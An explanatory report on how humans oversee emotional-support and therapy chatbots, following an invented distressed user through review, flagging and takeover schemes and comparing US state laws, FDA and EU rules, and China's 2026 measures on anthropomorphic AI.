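# Human oversight of emotional-support chatbots in clinical care and consumer products

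## What a human in the loop means for a chatbot that gives emotional support

An emotional-support chatbot is a program that people talk to about how they feel, for comfort, advice or company. Some are part of a clinic's treatment, but most use happens on general assistants such as ChatGPT and on apps that offer a simulated friend or partner. A bad reply can hurt someone in distress, and a person in danger may tell only the chatbot, so lawmakers, professional bodies and companies often call for a "human in the loop". Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed US adults and found that the public wants one too, at least in medicine.

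The phrase "human in the loop" covers any arrangement in which a person can affect what the chatbot says or what happens to the user. It applies both to a psychologist who reads every reply before it goes out and to an analyst who reads a few old transcripts each month.

### The systems and the people who use them

Therapy chatbots such as Wysa and Youper lead the user through a structured programme. According to *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), these programmes usually include prompts for reflection, guided coping strategies and exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to notice and question the thoughts behind a bad mood.

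A between-session coaching tool offers similar exercises to a patient who already has a therapist. Combining the two is hard because the chatbot and therapist have to work on the same problems in the same therapeutic style, as the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson points out in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of experts' answers to policy questions. Jacobson compares the arrangement to two outside therapists sharing one patient, which most therapists will not do.

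Companion apps such as Replika sell an ongoing relationship. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) defines virtual companions as digital entities that simulate emotionally engaging interaction, in roles ranging from friend and mentor to romantic partner. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa et al., 2025) counts 110 such platforms but concludes that general-purpose tools still account for most of the one-sided attachments people form with AI.

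Those general-purpose assistants were never meant for the job. Huang and colleagues read Reddit discussions to learn why people turn to them anyway, and found that users valued a listener who is always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and whom they do not feel they are burdening. (People who post on Reddit may not resemble other users, as the researchers acknowledge.)

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the survey question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots at all. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, which charts the same survey, reports that one in ten used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get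 emotional support* puts the share using them for emotional support at 20% for adults under 30 and 2% for those 65 and over. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked a broader question at almost the same time, about mental health information or advice in the past year, and got 16%. Nine percent of adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, reported that almost one in five adolescents use chatbots for mental health advice.

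Other surveys found higher rates. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31% of regular users, including people who asked for help with decisions. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a similar share among adult users of generative AI, rising to almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The preprint *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, which seems to describe the same study, gives 29.3% of 584 users. The highest of these figures is from a George Mason University survey of 507 US adults, described in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey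 Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*, in which 53.6% used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs.

Part of this spread arises because some surveys counted all adults and others counted only chatbot users. Pew's one in ten adults is roughly one in five chatbot users, which is closer to the results from the users-only surveys. "Managing stress" also covers much more than "emotional support". For the United States, the Pew and KFF figures are safer to rely on, since both describe all adults and come from larger samples.

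Companies can also get counts from their own logs, as OpenAI has done for users in crisis. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and classed roughly 38,000, or 6%, as requests for personal guidance. That category includes career, legal and money questions, so the figure does not measure how often people seek emotional support.

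KFF found that only 42% of the people who had used AI for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional. For many of the others, the company that runs the chatbot may be the only organisation able to notice that something is wrong.

### How a chatbot infers emotion

Software can only infer a feeling from its outward signs. Chavan and colleagues list language, facial expression, gesture and tone of voice. A common method for text is to sort each message into categories. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe EmoCBT, a system of this kind that they built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more of it). An experienced counsellor wrote a guideline on distress in young adults, and the researchers turned it into standing instructions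 for the model. The model labels each message green for no stress, yellow for possible distress or red for serious distress.

The chatbot's next step depends on the colour. A green message gets a friendly reply. A yellow one triggers a second request to the model to name the emotions in the message, such as anxiety, loneliness or self-doubt. If the message is very short, the chatbot first asks for more detail. A red message stops the dialogue, and the user receives details of helplines and counselling services. Wen and colleagues illustrate the yellow route with a first-year student who is nervous about exams and presentations. The system identifies anxiety and self-doubt, the student picks anxiety, and the chatbot then asks CBT-style questions about the fear of public speaking.

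With voice, software can also measure pitch, loudness and pace, and combine those measurements with the words. A typed "I'm fine" gives it much less information. A general-purpose assistant may have no separate step for detecting emotion, so its replies vary only with the wording of the conversation. The emotion label matters for oversight because in many designs it determines whether a person ever reviews the conversation.

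### The forms of oversight

The table starts with the closest form and moves outward. Human takeover comes last because it can follow any of the others.

| Form | What the person sees | When | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | The user's message, the chat history and the chatbot's draft reply | Before each reply reaches the user | The wording of every reply |
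| Live monitoring | The conversation as it unfolds, perhaps beside several others | During the conversation or soon after | What happens next, though not a reply that has already gone out |
| Review of flagged conversations | Only the conversations, or extracts, that software picked out as possibly dangerous | After the flag, once a reviewer reaches it in the queue | What happens to this user, for example through a message or an escalation |
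| Sampled review | A chosen part of past conversations | Often days or weeks later | The system: its instructions, its training, the threshold for a flag |
| Human takeover | The transcript so far and each new message | From the handover onward | Everything on the service's side of the conversation, since the person now writes it |

Escalation means passing the case to someone outside the conversation, such as a clinician, a crisis line, a relative or an emergency service. Writers on AI often call the combination of automatic flagging and sampled review "human on the loop", because the person is not involved in every reply.

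Before building EmoCBT, Wen and colleagues studied approval before sending. They asked four psychologists from university student support teams to moderate conversations between a virtual human and an actor who played a stressed student. Each psychologist had live views of the virtual human and the actor, a summary, the chat history and a recommended reply to approve, edit or replace. They often approved the drafts unchanged when the student's messages were calm or moderately stressed. For highly stressed messages, they frequently edited or rewrote the drafts, which they found vague, short on empathy or "robotic". This suggests that the drafts were weakest when the stakes were highest, but a study with four psychologists and one actor cannot show how well approval would work over a full working week.

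The differences between the forms are easiest to see in a single conversation. Joan, an invented user who works in a payroll office, opens a chatbot at 10.40 on a Tuesday night. She complains that a new computer system has doubled her work and that her manager blames her for its errors. By 11.05 she has mentioned three weeks of bad sleep and a sister whose calls she no longer answers. At 11.20 she writes that the office would manage perfectly well without her, and so would everybody else. At 11.45 she writes that she can't see a reason to still be here next month. She closes the app at 11.52.

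Under approval before sending, a reviewer has been reading Joan's messages since 10.40. When her 11.20 message arrives, the reviewer sees the chatbot's draft reply, perhaps something warm about how much her colleagues must value her. The reviewer can delete it and ask Joan directly whether she is thinking about suicide. This requires a qualified person on duty late on a Tuesday and delays every reply.

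Under live monitoring, an attentive person would also learn of the danger at about 11.20. The chatbot would already have sent its warm but irrelevant reply, but the monitor could still intervene. If "soon after" means that the day shift reads the night's conversations at nine, Joan will have been offline for nine hours by then.

With flagging, a person would learn of Joan even later, and it is less certain that anyone would. Her 11.20 message doesn't mention death, so a scheme like EmoCBT's might well label it yellow, which prompts more questions from the chatbot but no call to a human. The 11.45 message might turn the label red, but a person would still learn of her only after the flag had waited in the queue. Much depends on whether the software scores messages singly or reads the whole conversation. The lost sleep, the sister and the remark about the office are each fairly ordinary, so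 a system that scores them one by one may never raise a flag, and nobody would find out.

With sampled review, usually nobody finds out about a conversation like Joan's. If reviewers read one conversation in a thousand at random, the chance that anyone ever sees hers is 0.1%. A reviewer who draws it two weeks later is too late to help her on that Tuesday night, but can lower the flagging threshold so that the next person who writes something like her 11.20 message reaches a human.

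Takeover has to be triggered by an approver, a monitor, a flag, or Joan herself pressing a button to ask for a person. In a service with no other oversight, that button is the only way a human would learn about her that night. If nobody is on shift to answer, the chatbot can still display a crisis line's number, but no human is alerted unless Joan calls it.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

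A person's place in one of these arrangements does not guarantee that the person can do anything useful. Four conditions have to hold together.

The first is information. A reviewer who sees only an extract from 11.45 doesn't know about the sleep or the sister, and may think the message is about quitting a job. The second is competence, meaning the training to recognise danger in indirect language and to know what to say next. The psychologists who rewrote the "robotic" drafts had this training, but a general content moderator may not.

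The third condition is that the reviewer has enough time. If one person approves replies in twenty conversations and each user writes every two minutes, ten drafts arrive every minute and the reviewer has six seconds for each. The reviewer also has to act early enough, before the user has left or come to harm.

Last, the reviewer must have the power to act, which means being able to change the reply, take over the conversation, or reach the user or someone near them. A clinic has a patient's phone number and perhaps a next of kin, while a consumer app may have only an email address. If any of the four is missing, the review is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but the reviewer cannot change the outcome.

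The answer can differ for the user and for the system. Sampled review fails Joan on time and on power, almost by definition. It may still meet all four conditions as a way to improve the chatbot for later users, if the reviewers understand what they read and the company acts on it. A company that cites its sampled review as protection for people in crisis is claiming a benefit that sampled review cannot provide.

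People also have limits that good arrangements do not remove. In the Academy's collection, Robert Levenson mentions fatigue and the difficulty of sustained attention, and Daniel Barron relays a warning about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. EmoCBT is a small example of how hard this bias is to spot. A human mediator could overrule the colour label, but none did during the study. The labels may have been right, or perhaps nobody questioned them.

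### Supervising the system and treating the user

The human in the loop may be a supervisor who watches the chatbot, corrects it and responds to alarms, or a clinician who treats the user and takes responsibility for their care. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences ties the choice to what the chatbot is for. If it is therapy, the human is a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors whether it works and manages any harm. Without that clinician, the chatbot resembles an over-the-counter medicine, and regulators would check the truth of its claims as they do for those medicines. If it is a friend or companion, it might need much less oversight, although the Academy says safety concerns would remain, especially for children and people with severe mental illness. Some US states now regulate the use of chatbots for therapy by statute.

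Either job can be done without the other. A safety reviewer at a consumer company might send Joan a helpline number at 11.50, close the case and never learn what happened to her. Her own therapist, if she had one, might recommend a coaching app and ask about it every fortnight but never read the transcript, so Joan would be in treatment with nobody supervising the chatbot.

The experts in the Academy's collection disagree about whether a human must always be present, partly because they have different people in mind. Hank Greely would drop the requirement for any use in which developers can prove that the AI does at least as well alone, but would still leave it to people to decide whether and how to use AI at all. Arthur Kleinman says a human must "always" be present, and one of the people Kleinman has in mind is an outside expert who assesses whether patients get better. Of the three, only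 Jacobson describes someone who might have read Joan's message that night. Jacobson, whose team monitored conversations in a trial of the chatbot Therabot, wants clinicians who can review exchanges and step in during a crisis, and considers no generative AI ready to work in mental health care without them.

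## What the law requires when AI is used in therapy or sold as treatment

In the United States, states license therapists, so most rules on AI in therapy are state laws. These laws apply to licensed professionals and to companies that offer something as therapy. They mostly do not cover general-purpose assistants that are not offered as therapy, even though many people in distress write to one first. Separate laws on companion chatbots fill part of that gap.

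Several of the therapy laws depend on the term "therapeutic communication". The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning restrictions on the use of artificial intelligence relating to psychotherapy services* (2026) defines it as any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that amounts to psychotherapy. Its examples include offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. If Joan, the payroll worker who wrote to a chatbot, had used one supplied by her clinic, its warm reply about how much her colleagues value her would have been therapeutic communication. The same reply from an assistant she had downloaded herself probably would not have been, because there would have been no clinical or professional setting.

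### Illinois and Nevada: no chatbot, even under supervision

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, and other states have borrowed much of its wording. Only a licensed professional may offer therapy in Illinois. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) says the act lets therapists use AI for two kinds of work. Administrative support includes scheduling, reminders and billing. Supplementary support is closer to the treatment and includes keeping therapy notes and using data to track a client's progress. Neither may involve therapeutic communication.

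The therapist keeps full responsibility for whatever the AI system produces. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get consent. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or engage directly in therapeutic communication with clients.

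The Illinois act's rule on direct interaction has no exception for supervision, so a psychologist who let AI talk with clients would break it even while watching every exchange live. Having a therapist approve AI-drafted replies before they are sent also looks doubtful, since using AI to draft replies to a client's distress is using it for therapeutic communication, which the act does not permit. The human oversight in the act is therefore mostly oversight of documents.

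Illinois also forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states. Lawmakers may have meant to keep software from making clinical judgements, but the rule also covers a tool that oversight often depends on. A licensed Illinois therapist who used colour labels like EmoCBT's to decide which messages to read first would seem to be breaking the law.

Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, permits even less. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, a mental health provider may use AI only for administrative tasks, such as managing records and organising notes, and must independently check the accuracy of any report or data the AI compiles. Companies may not program a system to deliver services that fall within a mental health professional's scope of practice, or present it as a therapist or a source of professional care.

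### Utah: therapists behind the product

Utah's 2025 law on "mental health chatbots", HB 452, instead allows them to talk to users with no clinician in the conversation. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI, and the law restricts advertising in the chat and the sale of users' health information. A company gains a defence against some legal claims if it files and follows a written policy. The policy must involve licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot, and require the company to test it before release and regularly afterwards.

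These therapists supervise the system and do not have to read any particular user's messages. Utah's approach might have given Joan a better chatbot, but it would not have required anyone to notice her that night.

### Colorado: a therapist in the conversation

Colorado's act, which the governor approved on 3 June 2026, allows a chatbot to speak to a therapy client only if the therapist, the AI and the client are all interacting in real time, a condition that few services could meet. The act calls this "synchronous" interaction, and the definition requires "active participation between the client and the licensee". Reviewing an interaction afterwards does not count. Lawmakers set 12 August 2026 as the start date unless opponents forced a referendum.

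This is the most exact wording on timing in any of these laws. It rules out supervising therapy by reviewing samples or flagged conversations, or by the kind of live monitoring in which a day shift reads the night's transcripts. Silent live monitoring probably fails too, because a therapist who only watches isn't actively participating. Approving replies before they are sent might qualify if the therapist is at the keyboard while the client writes, but it would be hard to defend if the client wrote at midnight and the therapist approved a reply at nine the next morning.

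A therapist who has to be present saves little time by using the chatbot. The chatbot also can't be available late at night unless the therapist is working then too, and late-night availability is one of the main attractions of these products.

The Colorado General Assembly set looser requirements for other AI output. A therapist must review and approve AI-generated treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations, but legislators didn't specify when. A therapist must also take responsibility for reviewing AI-written notes and analyses. Using AI to record or transcribe a session requires the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and a therapist may not turn away a client who refuses.

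Colorado's law has wide exemptions. Therapists may use or recommend tools for coaching, journaling, therapeutic homework, mood monitoring and much else, provided the tool does not diagnose or treat a mental health disorder and states clearly that it is no substitute for clinical care. Safety planning, in which a person works out in advance what to do in a suicidal crisis, is also exempt. A therapist could therefore recommend a coaching app that helps a client write such a plan, and nobody would have to read the conversation or the plan. The law is stricter about therapy than about wellness tools, although both can involve much the same conversation.

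Another exemption covers products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised or has chosen not to regulate actively. These products also must not diagnose or treat a mental health disorder, so the exemption seems to exclude the products one would expect it to cover. If the FDA cleared a chatbot to treat depression, a Colorado therapist could apparently use it only in a live three-way session.

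Companies may not suggest in an AI system's advertising, interface or output that it provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist, even if they employ no therapists. They also may not imply that chats with it are as confidential as sessions with a therapist. The same rules apply to everyone else.

### Vermont: "reviews and approves"

Vermont's law took effect when the governor signed it on 17 June 2026. According to VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026), lawmakers mainly intended to prohibit "independent AI therapy bots". The word "independent" matters because the final law is far more open to supervised AI than the original bill was.

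As introduced, the bill barred mental health professionals from using AI to interact directly with clients or to detect emotions, much as Illinois law does. They could use AI to help with other work if they kept "clinical responsibility", defined as a duty "to review, approve, and remain legally accountable for any use of artificial intelligence". An amended version kept that definition but replaced the ban on direct interaction with a ban on AI independently making decisions, diagnoses or treatment plans.

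The definition and the phrase "clinical responsibility" were both dropped. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) bars companies from offering mental health services, through AI or otherwise, unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved research study. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law, provided the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services".

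It is unclear whether that means reading every message. The act defines mental health services as those provided "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and its examples of therapeutic communication include offering reassurance or empathy in response to distress. On that basis, each of the chatbot's replies to Joan would be part of the service, and someone would have to approve each one before it was sent.

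The next sentence of the act suggests a looser reading of "approves". It extends the permission to software that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved, as long as a professional prescribes or recommends it. Someone who prescribes a digital treatment doesn't normally approve each thing it displays. If a prescription is enough there, "approves" could mean approving a tool for a particular patient and checking on progress from time to time. The original definition would not have settled this either, because it referred to "any use" of AI, and a professional could approve a use once.

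The stricter reading fits the definitions better, but the looser one better explains the FDA clause. A cautious clinic would read everything first, at least when using a chatbot that the FDA has not authorised. Vermont's AI advisory council must report on professionals' use of AI by 15 January 2027 and could recommend clearer wording.

Vermont's act also sets few limits on who can do the reviewing. Its list of mental health professionals includes physicians, psychologists, peer support providers, unlicensed psychotherapists and "any other professional who provides mental health services". Colorado's list is also broad, since it includes registered and certified practitioners, but it is narrower than Vermont's. A reviewer could satisfy Vermont's law without being trained to recognise suicidal risk in a message as indirect as Joan's.

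### Which states allow a supervised chatbot

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. All seven ban chatbots that offer therapy by themselves, but Colorado and Vermont do not rule out chatbots that work with a professional. The table compares five states' rules for ordinary practice and excludes research and exempt wellness tools.

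| State | May a chatbot hold a therapeutic conversation? | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No, even under supervision | Take responsibility for AI-assisted notes and analyses; approve any AI-drafted treatment plan |
| Nevada | No, even under supervision | Check the accuracy of records and reports that AI compiles |
| Colorado | Only while a therapist takes part in real time | Join the conversation; approve recommendations and treatment plans |
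| Vermont | Yes, if a professional reviews and approves the service | Review and approve, with no stated time or method |
| Utah | Yes, with no clinician present | Nothing in the individual conversation; therapists help develop and review the product |

Whether the arrangement in the Therabot trial, where researchers monitored conversations, would be lawful depends on the state and on whether it is used for research or routine treatment. Colorado exempts research overseen by an ethics board, so a trial could go ahead there. If a clinic adopted the same arrangement as routine treatment, it would break the Illinois rule on direct interaction and, in most conversations, Colorado's rule on real-time participation. In Vermont, it would be lawful on the looser reading of "approves".

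### California's SB 903

California came close to joining the stricter states. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026. Its sponsors included the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists. The bill took its name and basic structure from the Illinois act.

As the California Board of Behavioral Sciences described it, the April version of the bill went further than Illinois by barring AI from assessing symptoms for urgency as well as from detecting emotions. Software that flags a possible suicide risk for a human to read is assessing urgency, so the bill would have removed one way of alerting a therapist. The bill was more flexible than Illinois about direct conversation. It let AI interact with clients where this was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software.

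It also covered therapists who don't choose their own software, a common situation that the simpler laws don't address. If an employer required or authorised an AI tool, the employer had to ensure that its deployment complied with the law, while the therapist remained responsible for using it in a clinically appropriate way. A therapist who chose the tool independently was responsible for both. This matters for oversight because employees may have no power to slow down if their clinic sets the number of conversations they must review.

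Lawmakers amended California's SB 903 several times over the summer. A State Senate press release said the bill would limit therapists to administrative and supplementary uses of AI and prohibit AI from "independently interacting with clients". The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate agreed to the final text 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB903* (2026). The governor vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but LegiScan records no override.

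California therapists therefore have no AI-specific duty to supervise like the one in SB 903. The state's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from letting an AI system imply that it is a licensed health professional, but a company can comply without having a human read any conversations.

### The dispute over bans

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, objects that bans stop professionals from supervising AI. An Illinois psychologist who thinks a patient would benefit from practising with a chatbot between sessions can't set one up and read the transcripts. The patient can still use a general-purpose assistant, but no professional will see the conversation. Much of the use of AI for mental health is already unsupervised, since most people who used it this way in KFF's survey had not followed up with a professional.

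Supporters of bans start with accountability. Padilla's fact sheet for SB 903, quoted by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, argues that therapists bring clinical judgement, training and a duty of care, while AI has none of a licensed professional's legal or ethical responsibilities, and that commercial interests should not come before Californians' wellbeing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Mental health professionals* (2026) refers to people relying too heavily on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight, and to companion chatbots whose therapeutic advice had in some cases led to "tragic outcomes". The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Mental health professionals* (2026) raises concerns about chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors and psychologists.

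Those examples support banning chatbots that practise alone or pose as clinicians. They don't show any danger from chatbots supervised by a therapist, which R Street wants to keep legal.

A better argument for also banning supervised chatbots is that clinics can easily promise supervision that is hard to verify. An investigator enforcing the Illinois rule only has to show that the chatbot conversed with a client, while one enforcing Vermont's has to find out what the professional read, when, and whether the professional could have changed anything. If clinics cut costs by giving one therapist hundreds of conversations to approve, the review becomes a formality, and patients may trust the chatbot more because a clinic endorses it.

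The effect of banning therapists from offering supervised chatbots depends largely on what their clients do instead. Clients who see the therapist more often lose little, but those who turn to a consumer app end up using a chatbot that no clinician supervises. Complaints to regulators are little help so far in determining which is more common. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had received only a few about AI in the past year, and the ones it describes concern therapists' own conduct, such as using AI to write notes against a client's wishes or to guide what they said during a session.

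R Street's objection is strongest against the Illinois and Nevada laws, under which supervision does not change what is lawful. It has some force against Colorado's law, because a therapist there can supervise only by being present. It hardly applies to Vermont's law, whose weakness is that "reviews and approves" might require very little.

### The FDA and chatbots sold as treatment

State law mostly governs who may practise therapy, while the FDA regulates products. Software intended to treat a disorder such as depression is generally a medical device, and all but the lowest-risk types need FDA authorisation. Software marketed only for relaxation or everyday stress can count as a general wellness product, which the FDA largely does not regulate. Whether the FDA reviews a chatbot therefore depends largely on what the company claims it does.

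On 6 November 2025 the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, about mental health devices built on generative AI. At that point the FDA had authorised none. Members discussed a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, and riskier variants, including one sold without a prescription and one for children. They thought the technology might help people who can't get a therapist, but they wanted safeguards, including a reliable way to reach a human in a crisis and continued monitoring once the product is in use. They were more wary of versions with no clinician involved.

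That advice is closer to Vermont's law than to Illinois's, since it assumes that a chatbot might treat patients if people remain responsible for them. It does not specify how many conversations anyone would read. The FDA's guidance on general wellness products, reissued in January 2026, covers which products the agency does not regulate as devices and sets no standard for supervising a therapy chatbot.

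### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act describes human oversight in more detail than any of the American laws, but it applies to fewer chatbots than one might expect. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

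Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to meeting the conditions for meaningful oversight, but it doesn't say when a person must see a conversation. It ties the amount of oversight to the risk and the setting. A maker could try to comply by having a person approve messages before they are sent, monitor conversations live or review flagged ones, and would have to justify the choice.

A therapy chatbot is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Under EU device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment. Self-certified devices, wellness apps and general-purpose assistants are not high-risk on this basis.

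The act originally applied Article 14 to such devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind a therapy chatbot regulated as a medical device.

The other likely route to high-risk status is emotion recognition, which the act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Such data comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and can include their face, tone of voice or gait. A chatbot that labels users as anxious or lonely based only on the meaning of what they type falls outside this definition, because it interprets their words and doesn't measure their body or behaviour. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the act's prohibited practices also exclude emotion inferred from written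 text, but they include emotion inferred from the way someone types.

EmoCBT's colour labels for typed messages would therefore not count as emotion recognition under EU law, however sensitive the conclusions drawn from them. If its developers added software that judged distress from a student's voice, the definition would apply. A university would then have to consider the act's ban on emotion recognition in education, which exempts medical and safety purposes.

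## What the law requires of companion and general-purpose chatbots

If Joan had downloaded her chatbot herself, consumer law rather than the therapy laws would determine whether the company had to do anything when she wrote that she couldn't see a reason to still be here next month.

Lawmakers have two main options for when a user is in crisis. A duty to refer requires the company to tell the user where to find help, usually by displaying a crisis line's number, which software can do alone. A duty to provide a human requires the company to have someone read the conversation or answer the user. American states have generally chosen the duty to refer. China proposed a duty to provide a human in December 2025 but left it out of the final rules less than four months later.

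### China's draft: an operator takes over

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 27 December 2025 for "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. Article 11 of the draft, as translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, required companies to be able to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. When a company identified a threat to someone's life, health or property, it had to send soothing messages, encourage the user to seek help and offer professional assistance. If the user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, human operators had to take over the conversation, and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact promptly.

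Software could handle everything up to the takeover. The draft did not specify what training the operator needed or how quickly they had to take over. Another article required companies to tell users that they were talking to AI and not a person, but the draft did not require the operator to tell the user that a person had joined. A user could therefore have still believed they were talking to AI after the operator took over.

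Joan might not have triggered the takeover. Her 11.20 remark that everybody would manage without her is not explicit, and a company could argue that her 11.45 message isn't either. If the 11.45 message did count, an operator would have had seven minutes to reach her before she closed the app.

### The final Measures: a relative gets the call

Five Chinese government agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* translates them in full. Under Article 13, a company that finds a user in a state of extreme emotion must promptly generate content that comforts the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, the company must take "necessary intervention measures such as providing corresponding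 assistance" and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It must do the same if the user is facing or has already suffered a major financial loss.

A company could apparently comply without any employee reading the message. Software could detect it, display a helpline number and text the emergency contact. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, describes the duty as a minimum responsibility to identify risks and respond to them. The deletion also looks deliberate, because the agencies made a matching change to the list of things to examine in a safety assessment, replacing the draft's "human takeover measures" with "intervention management" in the final version.

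Article 9, the closest thing to a staffing requirement, obliges companies to have content-management staff and technical measures suited to the service's type, size and users. Those staff could spend all their time reviewing samples or removing pornography and political content, and never see a message like Joan's in time to answer it. The draft already had a similar clause alongside the takeover rule, so the agencies did not add Article 9 to replace that rule.

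The Measures are still meant to ensure that someone learns of the danger, but that person is a parent, partner or friend, and nobody at the company has to check the alarm first. A relative can visit the user, which an operator can't, but may have no idea what to say and may even be the person the user is afraid of. Joan's emergency contact could well be the sister whose calls she has stopped answering. If the software wrongly flagged a remark about quitting her job, her sister would get a frightening message at midnight that a trained reviewer might have stopped.

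It is also unclear whether companies will always have someone to contact. The draft required guardian and emergency contact details only from minors and elderly users. The final version applies to users generally, but its wording is "necessary information such as users' age, guardians, or emergency contacts", which a company might read as letting an adult give only an age. Two legal scholars at Xiamen University, 董 and 汪 (2026), propose in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that companies collect these contacts at registration from minors, elderly people and anyone with an intellectual disability or mental health problem. That would help with users who disclose a condition when they sign up, but it would do little for someone like Joan, who has no diagnosis and whose trouble began three weeks ago.

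### Why the takeover rule disappeared

An official explanation for the change is hard to find. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports that an official of the internet regulator said the Measures aim to promote the "sound development and regulated application" of these services, but that aim could justify either version.

Outside commentators had raised two practical objections to the draft's requirement for human takeover. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, called it "a striking and logistically complicated requirement". They also relayed the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Unlike the logistical objection, Daum's would apply even if human operators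 cost nothing.

The rest of the final text suggests that cost mattered. Geopolitechs lists other requirements that the agencies relaxed, including a fixed annual audit of how companies handle minors' data and a ban on simulating the relatives of elderly users, and calls the result "more pragmatic". 董 and 汪 point out that the agencies also added a principle of giving equal weight to development and security. But the agencies banned virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, which is stricter than the draft's requirement of a guardian's consent. They were therefore willing to impose expensive rules to protect children, but apparently not to require an operator for suicidal adults.

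The takeover duty could return less visibly, through a technical standard specifying that "necessary intervention measures" include a trained person. Chinese regulators often write general rules and leave the details to such standards, and Singer and Sheehan report that the national cybersecurity standards committee had already called for submissions on one to accompany these rules.

### What Chinese companies did

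Several of China's largest AI companies removed features before the Measures took effect. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao dropped its user-built characters on 30 June, according to Maynard, in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*. ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, announced that its characters would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen scheduled the removal of humanlike and user-created characters for 10 July and of its wider agent functions for 15 July. People had built these characters for companionship, role play or tutoring. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes them from agents that shop or make bookings, which the companies kept.

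*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Qwen's users would lose access to their characters' settings and their past conversations. Doubao gave users until 15 October to view and export theirs. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that some users objected on the social network Weibo, citing long-term companionship.

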